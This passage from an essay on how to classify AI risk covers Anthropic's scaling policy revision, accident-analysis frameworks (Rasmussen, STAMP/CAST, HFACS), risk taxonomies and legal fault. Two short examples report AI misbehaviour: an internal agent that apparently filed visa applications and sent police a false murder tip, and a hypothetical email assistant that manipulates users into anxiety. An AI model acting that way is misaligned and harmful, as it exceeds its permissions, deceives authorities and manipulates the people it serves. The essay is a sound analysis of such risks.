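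Critics accept much of the reasoning but object to how Anthropic behaved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He credits the company with admitting the change before it had to act on it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka nevertheless considers the old policy unworkable. Mowshowitz also quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalls predicting years earlier that competition would erode Anthropic's commitments. A correct prediction is better evidence for the structural view than an explanation after the fact, but people are more likely to recall the predictions that came true.

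Commentators disagree about how much the policy ever bound Anthropic. An earlier version already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Mowshowitz argues that the new version goes further because Anthropic could now be the first to cross a dangerous threshold. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause. They first reacted badly to the revision but came to prefer that Anthropic state its limits honestly rather than make a commitment it would not keep.

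The history of the policy also suggests that reforming one company can change others. Within months of the first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. By Williams and Freund's count, 11 other companies have now done so, and the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A leading company therefore seems able to change the pressures on the others, at least where the changes are easy enough to copy.

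### Outside rules and internal reform

Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that countries usually change structural pressures through regulation and legal liability, which apply to every competitor at once. Such measures may also reduce several risks together. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that many social factors plausibly affect both the risk that AI systems seize control and the risk that people misuse them to cause a catastrophe. If a measure such as mandatory risk assessment works well against one of these risks, that is no clear reason to expect it to worsen the other.

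One proposal is strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was neither careless nor malicious. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone it injures, whatever precautions the owner took. Strict liability would give AI companies a financial reason to look for their own weaknesses. But Kahn warns that it might not work, could restrict open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. It would also deter the worst disasters less, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

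Outside rules often depend on what companies know about themselves. In October 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic revealed that one of its internal AI agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the governments involved months later, apparently because it had only recently found the incidents while searching its logs. The White House responded by ordering leading developers to disclose any known similar incidents immediately. A company that rarely searches its logs will have few known incidents to disclose, so the order will achieve little unless companies also improve their internal monitoring.

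Internal reform without outside rules has the opposite weakness, since a company can abandon it when it becomes expensive, but it can achieve a good deal before then. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That work required many departments with different priorities to cooperate, and he thinks they did so because the company had publicly declared the goal. He found that such goals worked when they were ambitious but achievable. He warns that people who consider a requirement unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose, which could happen with a badly written law as easily as with a company policy.

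Internal reforms can also make regulation easier. Karnofsky observes that, in the current political climate, lawmakers find it much easier to require practices that developers already follow. But laws written this way will leave out the expensive safeguards that no company adopts alone, which are the ones where competition matters most. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should, by its own logic, press harder for strong regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the Future of Life Institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

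Whether companies could solve the problem by agreement depends on whether they would all prefer a universal pause to a race. In a prisoner's dilemma they would, even though each does better by racing whatever the others do, so an enforceable agreement would benefit them all. Anthropic's policy describes the situation as a collective action problem, which fits this picture fairly well. Karnofsky disagrees, and believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If those companies would rather race than see everyone pause, they have no reason to sign an agreement, and only an imposed rule would work.

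### State projects and monopolies

Market pressure is weak when a government runs the only project in a country or one company has no serious rivals. Disasters can still happen under these conditions, as the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk did, so the structural argument must include another source of pressure.

The most obvious structural pressure on governments is rivalry with other states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from their speed. No authority can impose a common rule on states the way a national regulator can on companies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that states have still jointly restrained dangerous technologies, for example through the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage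 the ozone layer. Such agreements require a shared definition of the problem, technical means of monitoring and a credible way to punish violations.

It is also harder to imagine a replacement for a state project, because no similar organization operates under the same government. An investigator could compare it with projects in other countries or with the same agency in calmer years, but official secrecy would often make such comparisons difficult.

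A company with a clear lead would offer a more direct test. If competition is the main reason developers cut corners, such a company should slow down, and if it kept the same pace, its own priorities would more likely be the cause. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic committed to delaying development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The July 2026 version still contains an appendix on commitments related to competitors. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is far enough ahead, and it warns that it will often lack the information to be sure.

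## A scale from component fault to industry structure

A company's own priorities and the market around it often contribute to the same failure, and anyone who files that failure under one heading has to leave out part of the explanation. One way around this is to replace the headings with a scale that runs from a faulty component, through the team and the company, to the structure of the industry. But people who talk about such a scale may have any of three proposals in mind:

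- Levels: investigators sort the causes of an accident by where they arose, for example in the software, the company or the regulator.
- Shares: analysts estimate how much each source contributed, so that a risk might be 30% technical and 70% organizational.
- Labels: each event gets several independent descriptions, such as one for intent and one for timing.

These proposals require different evidence. The NTSB established that Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, so one cause of the Tempe crash lay within the company. It did not estimate how much of the risk that decision created, and such an estimate may not be possible.

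### Rasmussen's hierarchy

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen studied industrial accidents for decades, starting with control systems and gradually moving up to managers and lawmakers. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes six levels of control over a hazardous process: government, regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the work itself. Laws, policies and plans pass down through the levels, and people at each level have to interpret them and add local detail. Logs, reviews and incident reports pass back up.

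Each level also faces outside pressure, such as public opinion, market conditions or new technology. The levels adapt at different speeds, with technology changing faster than management, and management faster than law. Rasmussen reports that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed safety rules, which would be long enough for several generations of AI models.

He thought researchers had missed much of this because each discipline studied one level. Engineers looked at equipment, psychologists at operators and political scientists at governments. He wanted studies that followed a single hazard, such as a toxic chemical, through all the levels.

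In Rasmussen's account of how organizations fail, no instruction covers every detail of a job, so people try small variations in how they work. Managers reward the cheaper ones and staff prefer the easier ones, so working practices drift toward the edge of what is safe. Backup safeguards hide the drift, because breaching one of several has no visible effect. How far one person can safely deviate therefore depends on which safeguards other people have already weakened, often in departments that person never sees.

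One of Rasmussen's examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge. He traces the disaster to decisions about the ship's design, the harbors, cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and the crew's working patterns. Excess loads had made the ship less stable, and its transfer to Zeebrugge had changed the docking procedure. Each decision-maker was trying to run their own part of the business efficiently, and none of them could easily have seen the combined effect.

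This complicates the counterfactual test. If a crew member had closed the bow doors that day, the ferry would have survived the trip, but Rasmussen argues that in such cases another trigger would very likely have caused the accident at another time. The test's result therefore depends on whether it is applied to the accident or to the risk.

Rasmussen attributes the drift to competition, and cites court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the British chemical plant at Flixborough. Chernobyl fits this explanation less well because the Soviet state ran the plant, although production quotas may have had a similar effect. Because all four cases ended in disaster, they can't show how often organizations drift toward danger and then correct themselves.

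Rasmussen argued that a safety campaign can counter pressure to cut costs only while the campaign lasts, and that a wider safety margin may not help because people tend to use it up. He therefore preferred to make the limits of safe operation visible and let people practice working near them.

Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung analyzed particular accidents with a chart called an AcciMap, which arranges causes on six levels and connects them with arrows. One chart covers a truck that ran off a road and spilled oil into a drinking water supply. Snow, a narrow road and the truck's speed appear near the bottom. The higher levels include the transport company's schedules, the competition it faced, the budget for road maintenance, the rules on dangerous goods and national transport policy. Because the schedules and the competition are on the same chart, an investigator doesn't have to decide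 whether the spill was an organizational failure or a structural one.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, also arranges causes in levels, but focuses on how each level controls the one below. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that most safety tools date from a time when accidents usually began with a broken part. In her model, STAMP, an accident happens when no person or safeguard keeps a system within its safety limits, whether or not a part has broken.

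A controller can be a person, a program or a manager. Each acts on a model of the state of what it controls, and updates that model using feedback. Control can therefore fail because feedback is missing or late, or because the model was wrong from the start. For managers, Leveson also considers responsibility, authority and accountability.

She applies the model to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers were restarting the plant after replacing catalyst pellets, and warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene, a liquid. Designers and operators believed that it could not react with the pellets, but it did, and the pressure rose. An automatic system then closed the route to the flare, which burned off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. That trapped the gas, and a reactor exploded even though the safety devices had worked as designed.

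Leveson finds weak control at every higher level. The operators had no training in starting up the plant. Their instructions came from other operators who lacked the necessary experience, and no safety expert had reviewed the instructions. Tests had shown the catalyst to be safe with ethylbenzene, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed, even though similar incidents had happened at other Shell sites. Government inspectors had limited resources and mainly checked that the right procedures existed on paper. An AI developer that retrained a model but relied on safety tests of the previous version would make much the same mistake as Shell.

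Leveson's method for investigating accidents is called CAST. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* sets out nine steps, which investigators need not complete in order:

1. Identify the system and the hazard involved.
2. State the safety limits that should have contained the hazard.
3. Map who was responsible for enforcing those limits, what controls they had and what feedback they received.
4. List the events that led directly to the loss.
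5. Work out why the physical safeguards did not prevent it.
6. Move up one level at a time, and find out why people there allowed the weak control below them.
7. Look for poor coordination and communication across the whole system.
8. Trace how the system and its safeguards changed over time.
9. Recommend improvements.

The sixth step contains most of the organizational analysis. To explain why a decision seemed sensible at the time, investigators record what the decision-makers knew, what information they lacked, what pressures they faced and why their beliefs were mistaken.

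MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides, presents an analysis of the crash of Comair Flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The aircraft took off from the wrong runway, which was too short for it. Construction had changed the route to the correct runway, and the crew's chart was out of date. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot and human factors expert, carried out the analysis. Some of his findings are:

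| Who | What they did | What they believed |
|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Took off from runway 26 instead of runway 22 | They were on runway 22, and their chart was accurate |
| Airline | Left the local notice about airport changes out of the crew's papers | The airport's recorded broadcast would include it |
| Air traffic controller | Left some local notices out of the broadcast, and cleared the takeoff without checking the aircraft's position | The aircraft had reached runway 22 |
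| Airport authority | Put up only the minimum signs about the changed route | Following federal guidelines was safe enough |
| Federal air traffic managers | Gave only verbal guidance that two controllers should be on duty | The guidance was clear, and airports rarely used just one |

The airline relied on an incomplete broadcast from controllers, so neither organization gave the crew the warning. That gap would be hard to assign to a single level because it lay between the two. The analysis also found no failure in the aircraft.

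As the Comair table shows, the crash has no single place on the scale. The levels sort causes, and most serious accidents have causes at several levels. Anyone counting accidents by level has to add a rule, such as choosing the highest level at which somebody could reasonably have acted. That rule would determine the level assigned to many accidents, but neither Rasmussen's nor Leveson's work provides it.

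### A checklist that stops at the organization

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS, comes closer to a ready-made classification. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, wanted to make Reason's Swiss cheese model usable, and complained that he had never defined what the holes in the cheese were. They worked out an early version from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, then refined it with other military and civilian data. It has four levels:

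| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | A pilot misreads an emergency or breaks a rule |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Fatigue, illness or poor coordination among the crew |
| Unsafe supervision | A supervisor pairs two inexperienced pilots in bad weather, or ignores a known problem |
| Organizational influences | Cuts to training, unclear lines of authority or pressure to fly more often |

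Shappell and Wiegmann divide organizational influences into three categories. Resource management covers decisions about staff, money and equipment. Climate covers structure, policy and culture. Operational process covers schedules, incentives, procedures and oversight. These categories would fit much of what happened at Uber. Removing the second operator was a decision about resources, and rarely reviewing the camera footage was a weakness in oversight.

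The system has no level above the organization, so investigators can't use it to classify competition between developers or Arizona's lack of an approval process. That was a sensible choice for the US Navy, which has no commercial competitors. In a commercial industry, it could lead investigators to record a budget cut as a company's free choice when the market had left little alternative, so an AI version would need at least one more level.

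Sluss's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0* reports that US Department of Defense investigators have used HFACS since 2011 and that it is now in its eighth version. This long use suggests that investigators can work with an organizational category, though it doesn't prove that they apply it consistently or that it prevents accidents.

### Why shares do not add up

Levels show where causes arose, but someone with a limited budget also wants to know which causes matter most. Clarke and Whittlestone's objection to asking how much risk is structural also applies to asking what percentage of a risk is organizational. A simple example with invented numbers shows how much that percentage can vary.

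Suppose an AI model gives a dangerous answer in 10% of a certain kind of case, and the company's reviewers miss 20% of those answers. The chance of harm in each case is 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.02. The reviewers miss so many partly because the company has cut their time to keep up with its rivals. The company could improve the model or restore the review, or a government could ease the market pressure:

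| Remedy | Model fault rate | Review miss rate | Chance of harm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Halve the model's faults | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Restore the review | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 75% |
| Ease market pressure | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.0125 | 37.5% |

The remedies prevent many of the same harms, so the reductions can't be read as separate shares of the risk. They are 50% for the model, 75% for the organization and 37.5% for the industry, which add up to 162.5%.

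The share of the reduction attributed to each fix also depends on which one the company makes first. Improving the model first removes 50% of the original risk, and restoring the review then removes another 37.5% of it. Restoring the review first removes 75% of the original risk, and improving the model then removes only another 12.5% of it. Either way, the final chance of harm is 0.0025, which is 87.5% below the original.

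One could average over the possible orders, as the Shapley value in game theory does to divide a joint result. The model would then account for 31.25% of the original risk and the review for 56.25%. These figures depend on which remedies are available. If engineers could remove 90% of the faults instead of half, the model's figure would rise to 56.25% and the review's would fall to 41.25%, even though the present risk had not changed. The organizational share of a risk is therefore not well defined until someone specifies the remedies and a rule for dividing their combined effect.

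One cause can affect both rates in the multiplication, a weakness that *Unsafe at any AUC* finds in such estimates. Market pressure might make the company both train its models hastily and review them badly. If easing the pressure also lowered the fault rate to 0.08, the chance of harm would fall to 0.08 × 0.125, or 0.01, a reduction of 50% instead of 37.5%.

The table is still useful for choosing between remedies. If restoring the review costs less than halving the faults, the company should probably start there, and it doesn't need to know anyone's share to decide that. Easing market pressure looks like the weakest option, and might add nothing once the company has restored the review. But it could make the company less likely to cut the review again the following year, which a calculation for a single moment leaves out.

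### Several labels for each event

Labels avoid the problem of shares because they don't have to add up to anything. The largest effort of this kind for AI is a public database from MIT. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how it brings together 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. Each risk can have three causal labels:

| Label | Possible values |
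|---|---|
| Entity | Human, AI or other |
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional or other |
| Timing | Before deployment, after deployment or other |

A risk is "intentional" if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The classification has no category for organizations. Suppose an engineer at one company mistypes a line of code, and executives at another cut the testing budget without expecting harm. Both risks would probably count as human, unintentional and before deployment, although a company would prevent them in very different ways.

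A second set of labels sorts the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which include "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure". The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, defines governance failure as inadequate regulation and oversight that cannot keep pace with AI, which concerns governments more than the running of a company. The repository therefore has labels for the two ends of the scale, AI systems that lack robustness and companies racing each other, but none specific to the organizations in between.

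The idea was in the repository's source material, which includes the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues and its category of organizational risks. But the repository's causal labels grew out of a scheme that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016, based on when an AI system becomes dangerous and whether the cause lies inside or outside it. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the project, explains that the team revised this scheme over three rounds until its categories were stable.

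In a version of that account with data up to March 2025, the sources presented 39% of risks as caused by humans, 41% by AI, and 20% as having another cause or an unclear one. These figures reflect how authors write about risk and don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs. Coders followed the wording of the original documents and tried not to add their own interpretation, so if an author attributed a risk to "humans", the coders had no reason to ask whether those humans belonged to a badly run company.

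Adding "organization" to the list of entities would be easy but wouldn't work very well, because each risk gets only one value per label and coders put mixed cases under "other". A model error that got past a weak review would probably end up there. A separate yes-or-no label for an organizational breakdown would let coders record both the error and the weak review.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, goes further and uses seven labels, which he calls dimensions:

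| Dimension | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate harm or unintended harm |
| Competency | AI that succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful |
| Entity | Humans, AI or a combination |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting agents |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and unexpected interactions |
| Reach | Harm mainly to those involved, or harm that spills over to others |
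| Order | A direct effect or a later consequence of one |

Chin matches most of the values to suitable countermeasures. For unintentional risks, he lists better accountability and analysis of what caused past incidents. For risks with nonlinear causes, he recommends methods such as Leveson's hazard analysis. This partly meets the test that a classification should point to remedies. Chin has no separate label for an organization that ignores warnings, but its failures would often be unintentional, human and nonlinear, and the countermeasures he matches to those values would be reasonable.

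He combines the labels with pathways, which trace each risk step by step from hazard to event to consequences. An organizational weakness could appear as a risk source anywhere along a pathway. The pathway would also show what the weakness allowed to happen, which a label alone cannot do.

Some of the labels are hard to apply. Chin codes the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved. That seems odd for weapons that could kill many bystanders. Perhaps he counts the victims as involved because they are the attacker's targets, but another coder could easily have chosen the opposite value.

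### Where to stop tracing causes

Critics often object that levels provide no natural place to stop. An investigator can trace a missed warning to an overworked manager, then to a hiring freeze, to nervous investors, and eventually to interest rates. By the late 1990s Reason, who had done much to turn attention from operators to latent conditions, feared that investigators were tracing causes too far back. He argued that remote causes are present in many organizations that never have an accident, so they explain little about the ones that do, and that managers can rarely change them.

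The CAST slides suggest a partial answer. Investigators start with the physical process and add a higher level only when they need it to explain weak control they have already found. *Engineering a Safer World* adds that safety limits must be within the power of the system's designers or operators. An AI company that investigates a missed warning could therefore stop at the hiring freeze, which its executives control. A legislator might continue to the rules that shape investors' behavior. The stopping point would depend on who was investigating, which is acceptable for planning but awkward for a database shared by several parties.

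Leveson would also dispute that remote causes matter so little. In her view, the causes closest to an accident are usually unique to it, while systemic causes, such as complacency or poor management of change, contribute to many different accidents. Removing the systemic causes should therefore prevent more harm in total. Both arguments can be right, since a cause may be nearly useless for predicting one accident and still be worth removing across a whole industry. But Leveson's evidence, like Rasmussen's, comes mostly from disasters.

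### Finding what one looks for

In 2009 the safety researchers Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight manuals for accident investigators. They concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions in their manuals, which they called "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". If so, investigators who use a classification with a level for organizations will find organizational causes, whether or not those causes were important.

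Leveson agrees about the effect and uses it to argue for her own model. At a fertilizer plant she describes, an expert team used HAZOP, a standard method that looks for deviations from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for closing a gas supply valve, which later contributed to a hydrogen fire. This is good evidence that even careful people can miss what their method doesn't direct them to, though it comes from one plant and from the inventor of a competing method.

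The objection applies equally to classifications without an organizational level, whose users will tend to find faulty software and careless operators instead. A more serious problem is that users may find an organizational cause every time they look for one. According to the CAST slides, accidents almost always involve operator error, flawed management decisions, design flaws, problems with safety culture and deficient regulation. If that is right, a label that records only whether an organizational cause was present would apply to nearly every incident and do little to distinguish one from another.

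A stricter label could require investigators to name the specific breakdown and give evidence that the organization could have prevented the harm. Such evidence may be hard to get. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an AI agent used. These would help explain the agent's behavior, but they would rarely show whether a manager had read a warning. Investigators would also need internal messages and decision records to establish that.

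### Agreement and simplicity

Labels are of little use if people apply them differently. Shappell and Wiegmann report that tests have repeatedly shown HFACS to be reliable, but they developed the system themselves and had applied it mainly to military aviation. The MIT team had one reviewer code each risk and discussed cases where relevant, which doesn't measure how often reviewers agree.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a more recent study, gives AI incidents four labels, one of which names the organization that provided or deployed the system. On 100 incidents, a language model and a human coder agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. Jiao and colleagues' coders agreed much less about the kind of failure, though the two studies used different measures and cases. Identifying the company behind a chatbot is presumably easier than judging whether its management failed, so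 the high kappa doesn't show that coders would agree on that judgment.

Adding labels also gives coders more chances to disagree. If two coders agreed on each of seven labels 90% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all seven only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). This matters most to someone who wants to sort incidents by all seven labels at once. A researcher who only wants to count the incidents that involved an organizational breakdown can use that one label and ignore disagreements about the rest.

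The loss of simplicity is harder to avoid. Most people can remember misuse, accident and structure, but Chin's seven dimensions allow 192 combinations, even without the "variable" value he uses when a dimension isn't relevant. Few policymakers would find that helpful. A smaller set of three yes-or-no labels, for a technical fault, an organizational breakdown and outside pressure, might keep most of the benefit with only eight combinations. The Kenwood false alarm would get a yes for the first two and, on the published accounts, a no for the third.

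## Who is held responsible under each classification

In public debate, the name of a risk category often suggests who is to blame. "Misuse" suggests the user, and "structural risk" suggests lawmakers, who can change incentives but did not cause the harm in any ordinary sense. People disagree most about "accident", which some hear as an accusation of carelessness and others as an excuse. The students' lawsuit over the false alarm at Kenwood High School, however, doesn't depend on whether a database classifies the alarm as an accident.

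### The dispute over "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objected to classifying existential risk from AI as either accident or misuse. Existential risk is the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Krueger argued that calling such a disaster an accident absolves the people who developed and deployed the technology, although they should have known better. He thought "misuse" was no better because it suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He considered most existential risk from AI structural, and expected negligent deployment unless regulators stepped in.

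Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the terms have the opposite effect when a company releases a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as though no particular person or organization was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that without the structural framing, people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be careless.

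Steven Byrnes, another researcher, denied that calling something an accident means no one is to blame. Someone who closes their eyes while driving on a dare and hits a shop has had an accident and is to blame for it. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter wrote that road safety specialists are giving up the word because it excuses drivers, while a third wrote that people in aviation apply it to any unplanned loss, however seriously engineers took the risk.

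Much of this dispute is about usage, and a plainer phrase such as "unintended harm" would mostly settle it. Krueger thought "unintentional" would usually be the better word. To find out whether they disagreed about anything else, Byrnes proposed replacing "accident" with a long phrase meaning an incident that the people who started the AI did not specifically want. Krueger answered that the argument would still be misleading, because the phrase still implies a single AI program with identifiable makers.

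Byrnes and Krueger disagreed about what causes the danger. Byrnes wanted to know how one team could build a safe system, while Krueger thought the danger came largely from many teams under pressure, and that the teams might do better to agree not to build certain systems. They agreed that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories. If AI systems fighting on both sides of a war wiped out humanity in the crossfire, Byrnes would not call it misuse, and the AI would have been doing roughly what the generals wanted.

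Krueger objects that "accident" puts too little blame on developers and too much faith in their becoming more careful. These complaints are in some tension. Both can be true of a company that neglects a known danger under market pressure, since the pressure may explain the decision without excusing it. But the first complaint supports making the company pay for the harm, while the second supports rules that change what every company stands to gain.

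### Degrees of fault

Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, warned against swapping "accident" for "recklessness". A researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would assume that the word applied to somebody else. The law deals with this partly by asking what people knew, or should have known, as well as what they wanted. A comment on the post by Clarke and Whittlestone lists five legal degrees of fault, which the following examples illustrate:

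| Degree | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | They wanted the harm | A hacker uses AI to attack a power grid |
| Known side effect, or oblique intent | They knew the harm would follow | A police force adopts face recognition knowing that it will flag innocent people and that officers will have no time to check |
| Recklessness | They knew the harm might follow | Executives release a model after their risk officer warns that it could help hackers |
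| Negligence | They should have known | A chemical plant switches to a new catalyst without repeating the safety tests |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected them to know | Several faults interact in a way that a careful review would have missed |

The exact definitions vary between countries, and recklessness usually also requires that the risk was unreasonable to take.

Organizational failures can fall on any of the three middle rungs, since the category excludes both deliberate harm and dangers nobody could have known about. In the discussion of Krueger's post, Seb Farquhar likewise placed negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. The term "organizational failure" therefore identifies who failed but doesn't indicate how badly they behaved.

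Uber's case shows how hard it can be to choose between recklessness and negligence. The company knew before the Tempe crash that operators got distracted. The decision to remove the second operator looks reckless if the people who made it also understood how little else would stop the car, and negligent if they had never connected those facts.

### Fault without a guilty employee

The facts that reveal a danger are often known by different people. Suppose one engineer knows that a self-driving car's software makes no allowance for jaywalkers, a trainer knows that jaywalkers are common, and a manager knows that operators look at their phones. Someone who knew all three facts and carried on would be reckless, but none of these employees knows enough to be considered reckless. The company is still at fault if it could easily have brought the facts together and never tried.

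After the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster killed 193 people, prosecutors charged the ferry company, P&O European Ferries, with manslaughter. English law at the time required them to find a senior individual who was personally guilty and whose guilt could count as the company's. The evidence did not establish that anyone met this test, and in 1990 the judge directed the jury to acquit. The rule made a company harder to convict if it had spread responsibility for safety widely.

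Britain changed the law with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organization now commits a crime if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach, but prosecutors don't have to prove that any one manager was guilty. The Act comes close to making a severe organizational failure a crime in its own right.

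American courts have sometimes combined employees' knowledge, as in United States v. Bank of New England (1987), where a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. This makes it harder for a company to escape liability by dividing up its work, but it can be unfair because no one could combine everything the staff of a large company know. The British approach avoids this problem by looking at how the company was run.

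### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

The opposite danger is that the person closest to the harm takes all the blame. Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they shield the technology and the company behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone collapses to protect the passengers.

Uber reached a settlement with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. The county attorney for Yavapai County, Arizona, took the criminal case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest. In March 2019 she announced that she had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. The only person charged was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whom a grand jury indicted for negligent homicide in August 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

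Elish's description only partly fits. Vasquez had some control, since she chose to watch a television show, but Uber had made the decisions that left her as the main defense. Convicting her did not change those decisions, and the next operator would have faced the same conditions unless Uber changed them.

The decision not to charge Uber is also weaker evidence about its conduct than it may seem. A prosecutor has to prove a specific crime beyond reasonable doubt, which is much harder than showing that a company ran its tests badly. The prosecutor in this case also decided about eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture. Anyone who recorded only the NTSB's probable cause, the operator's inattention, would have held the operator responsible, as the prosecutors did.

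### A taxonomy based on accountability

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tried to build questions about responsibility into the categories themselves. Their taxonomy covers harm on the scale of a whole society and works like the fault trees that safety engineers use. A series of yes-or-no questions about an AI system's creators leads to one of six types:

| Type | What leads to it | Example |
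|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group created the technology | Trading programs from many companies interact and briefly wipe over a trillion dollars off the US stock market, as in 2010 |
| 2. "Bigger than expected" | The creators expected no major impact | Hate speech that a company generated to test a filter leaks onto the internet |
| 3. "Worse than expected" | The creators expected a major impact but no substantial risk | An email assistant learns to make users anxious, because they then accept more of its suggestions |
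| 4. Willful indifference | The creators expected the risk but did not intend harm | Managers never find it convenient to act on employees' concerns about a profitable system |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | The creators intended harm and were not acting for a state | Terrorists build an AI system to hurt people |
| 6. State weaponization | The creators intended harm on behalf of a state | An army uses AI in a war |

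Organizational failure has no type of its own. The first type applies only when no single institution is primarily responsible for the technology, so it covers responsibility spread among companies but not unclear lines of authority within one. Most organizational failures would fall under the second, third or fourth type, depending on what the creators expected.

If a company's safety team expects serious harm and its executives do not, the case could be type 3 or type 4, because the tree has no rule about whose expectation counts. Critch and Russell's story for type 4 includes such a disagreement. Some employees are worried, and one arranges an outside audit, but the system is too opaque for the auditors to find conclusive evidence, and the company carries on.

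A second difficulty is that classification in the tree depends on what the creators expected, while legal responsibility also depends on what they should have expected. A company that tested its product thoroughly and was unlucky belongs in the same type as one that never tested it. Worse, a company that looked for problems, found one and released the product anyway counts as indifferent, while one that avoided looking gets the milder label. Adding a question about whether the creators took reasonable steps to look for problems would fix this, and would separate many organizational failures from harms that careful creators did not foresee.

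The taxonomy also concentrates on creators, so a school district or police force that only uses an AI system has no clear place in it. Critch and Russell point out that a taxonomy can be complete but useless, as it would be if it sorted risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. A useful taxonomy should reveal new risks or suggest remedies, and their fourth type does suggest some. They argue that a company rarely reforms a profitable strategy without some chance of exposure or outside intervention, so they want regulators to examine AI companies continually, as they do food and drug companies.

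### What the law requires of developers

Some laws already place duties on AI developers as organizations. The rules that matter most for the leading companies are the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, was due to follow in January 2027.

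| | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Assign responsibility for serious risks at every level of the company, provide enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture | Publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover internal governance | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
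| Whistleblowers | Tell staff about the company's protections every year, and do not retaliate | Protect safety staff who report serious dangers, and give them an anonymous channel | No protections of its own |

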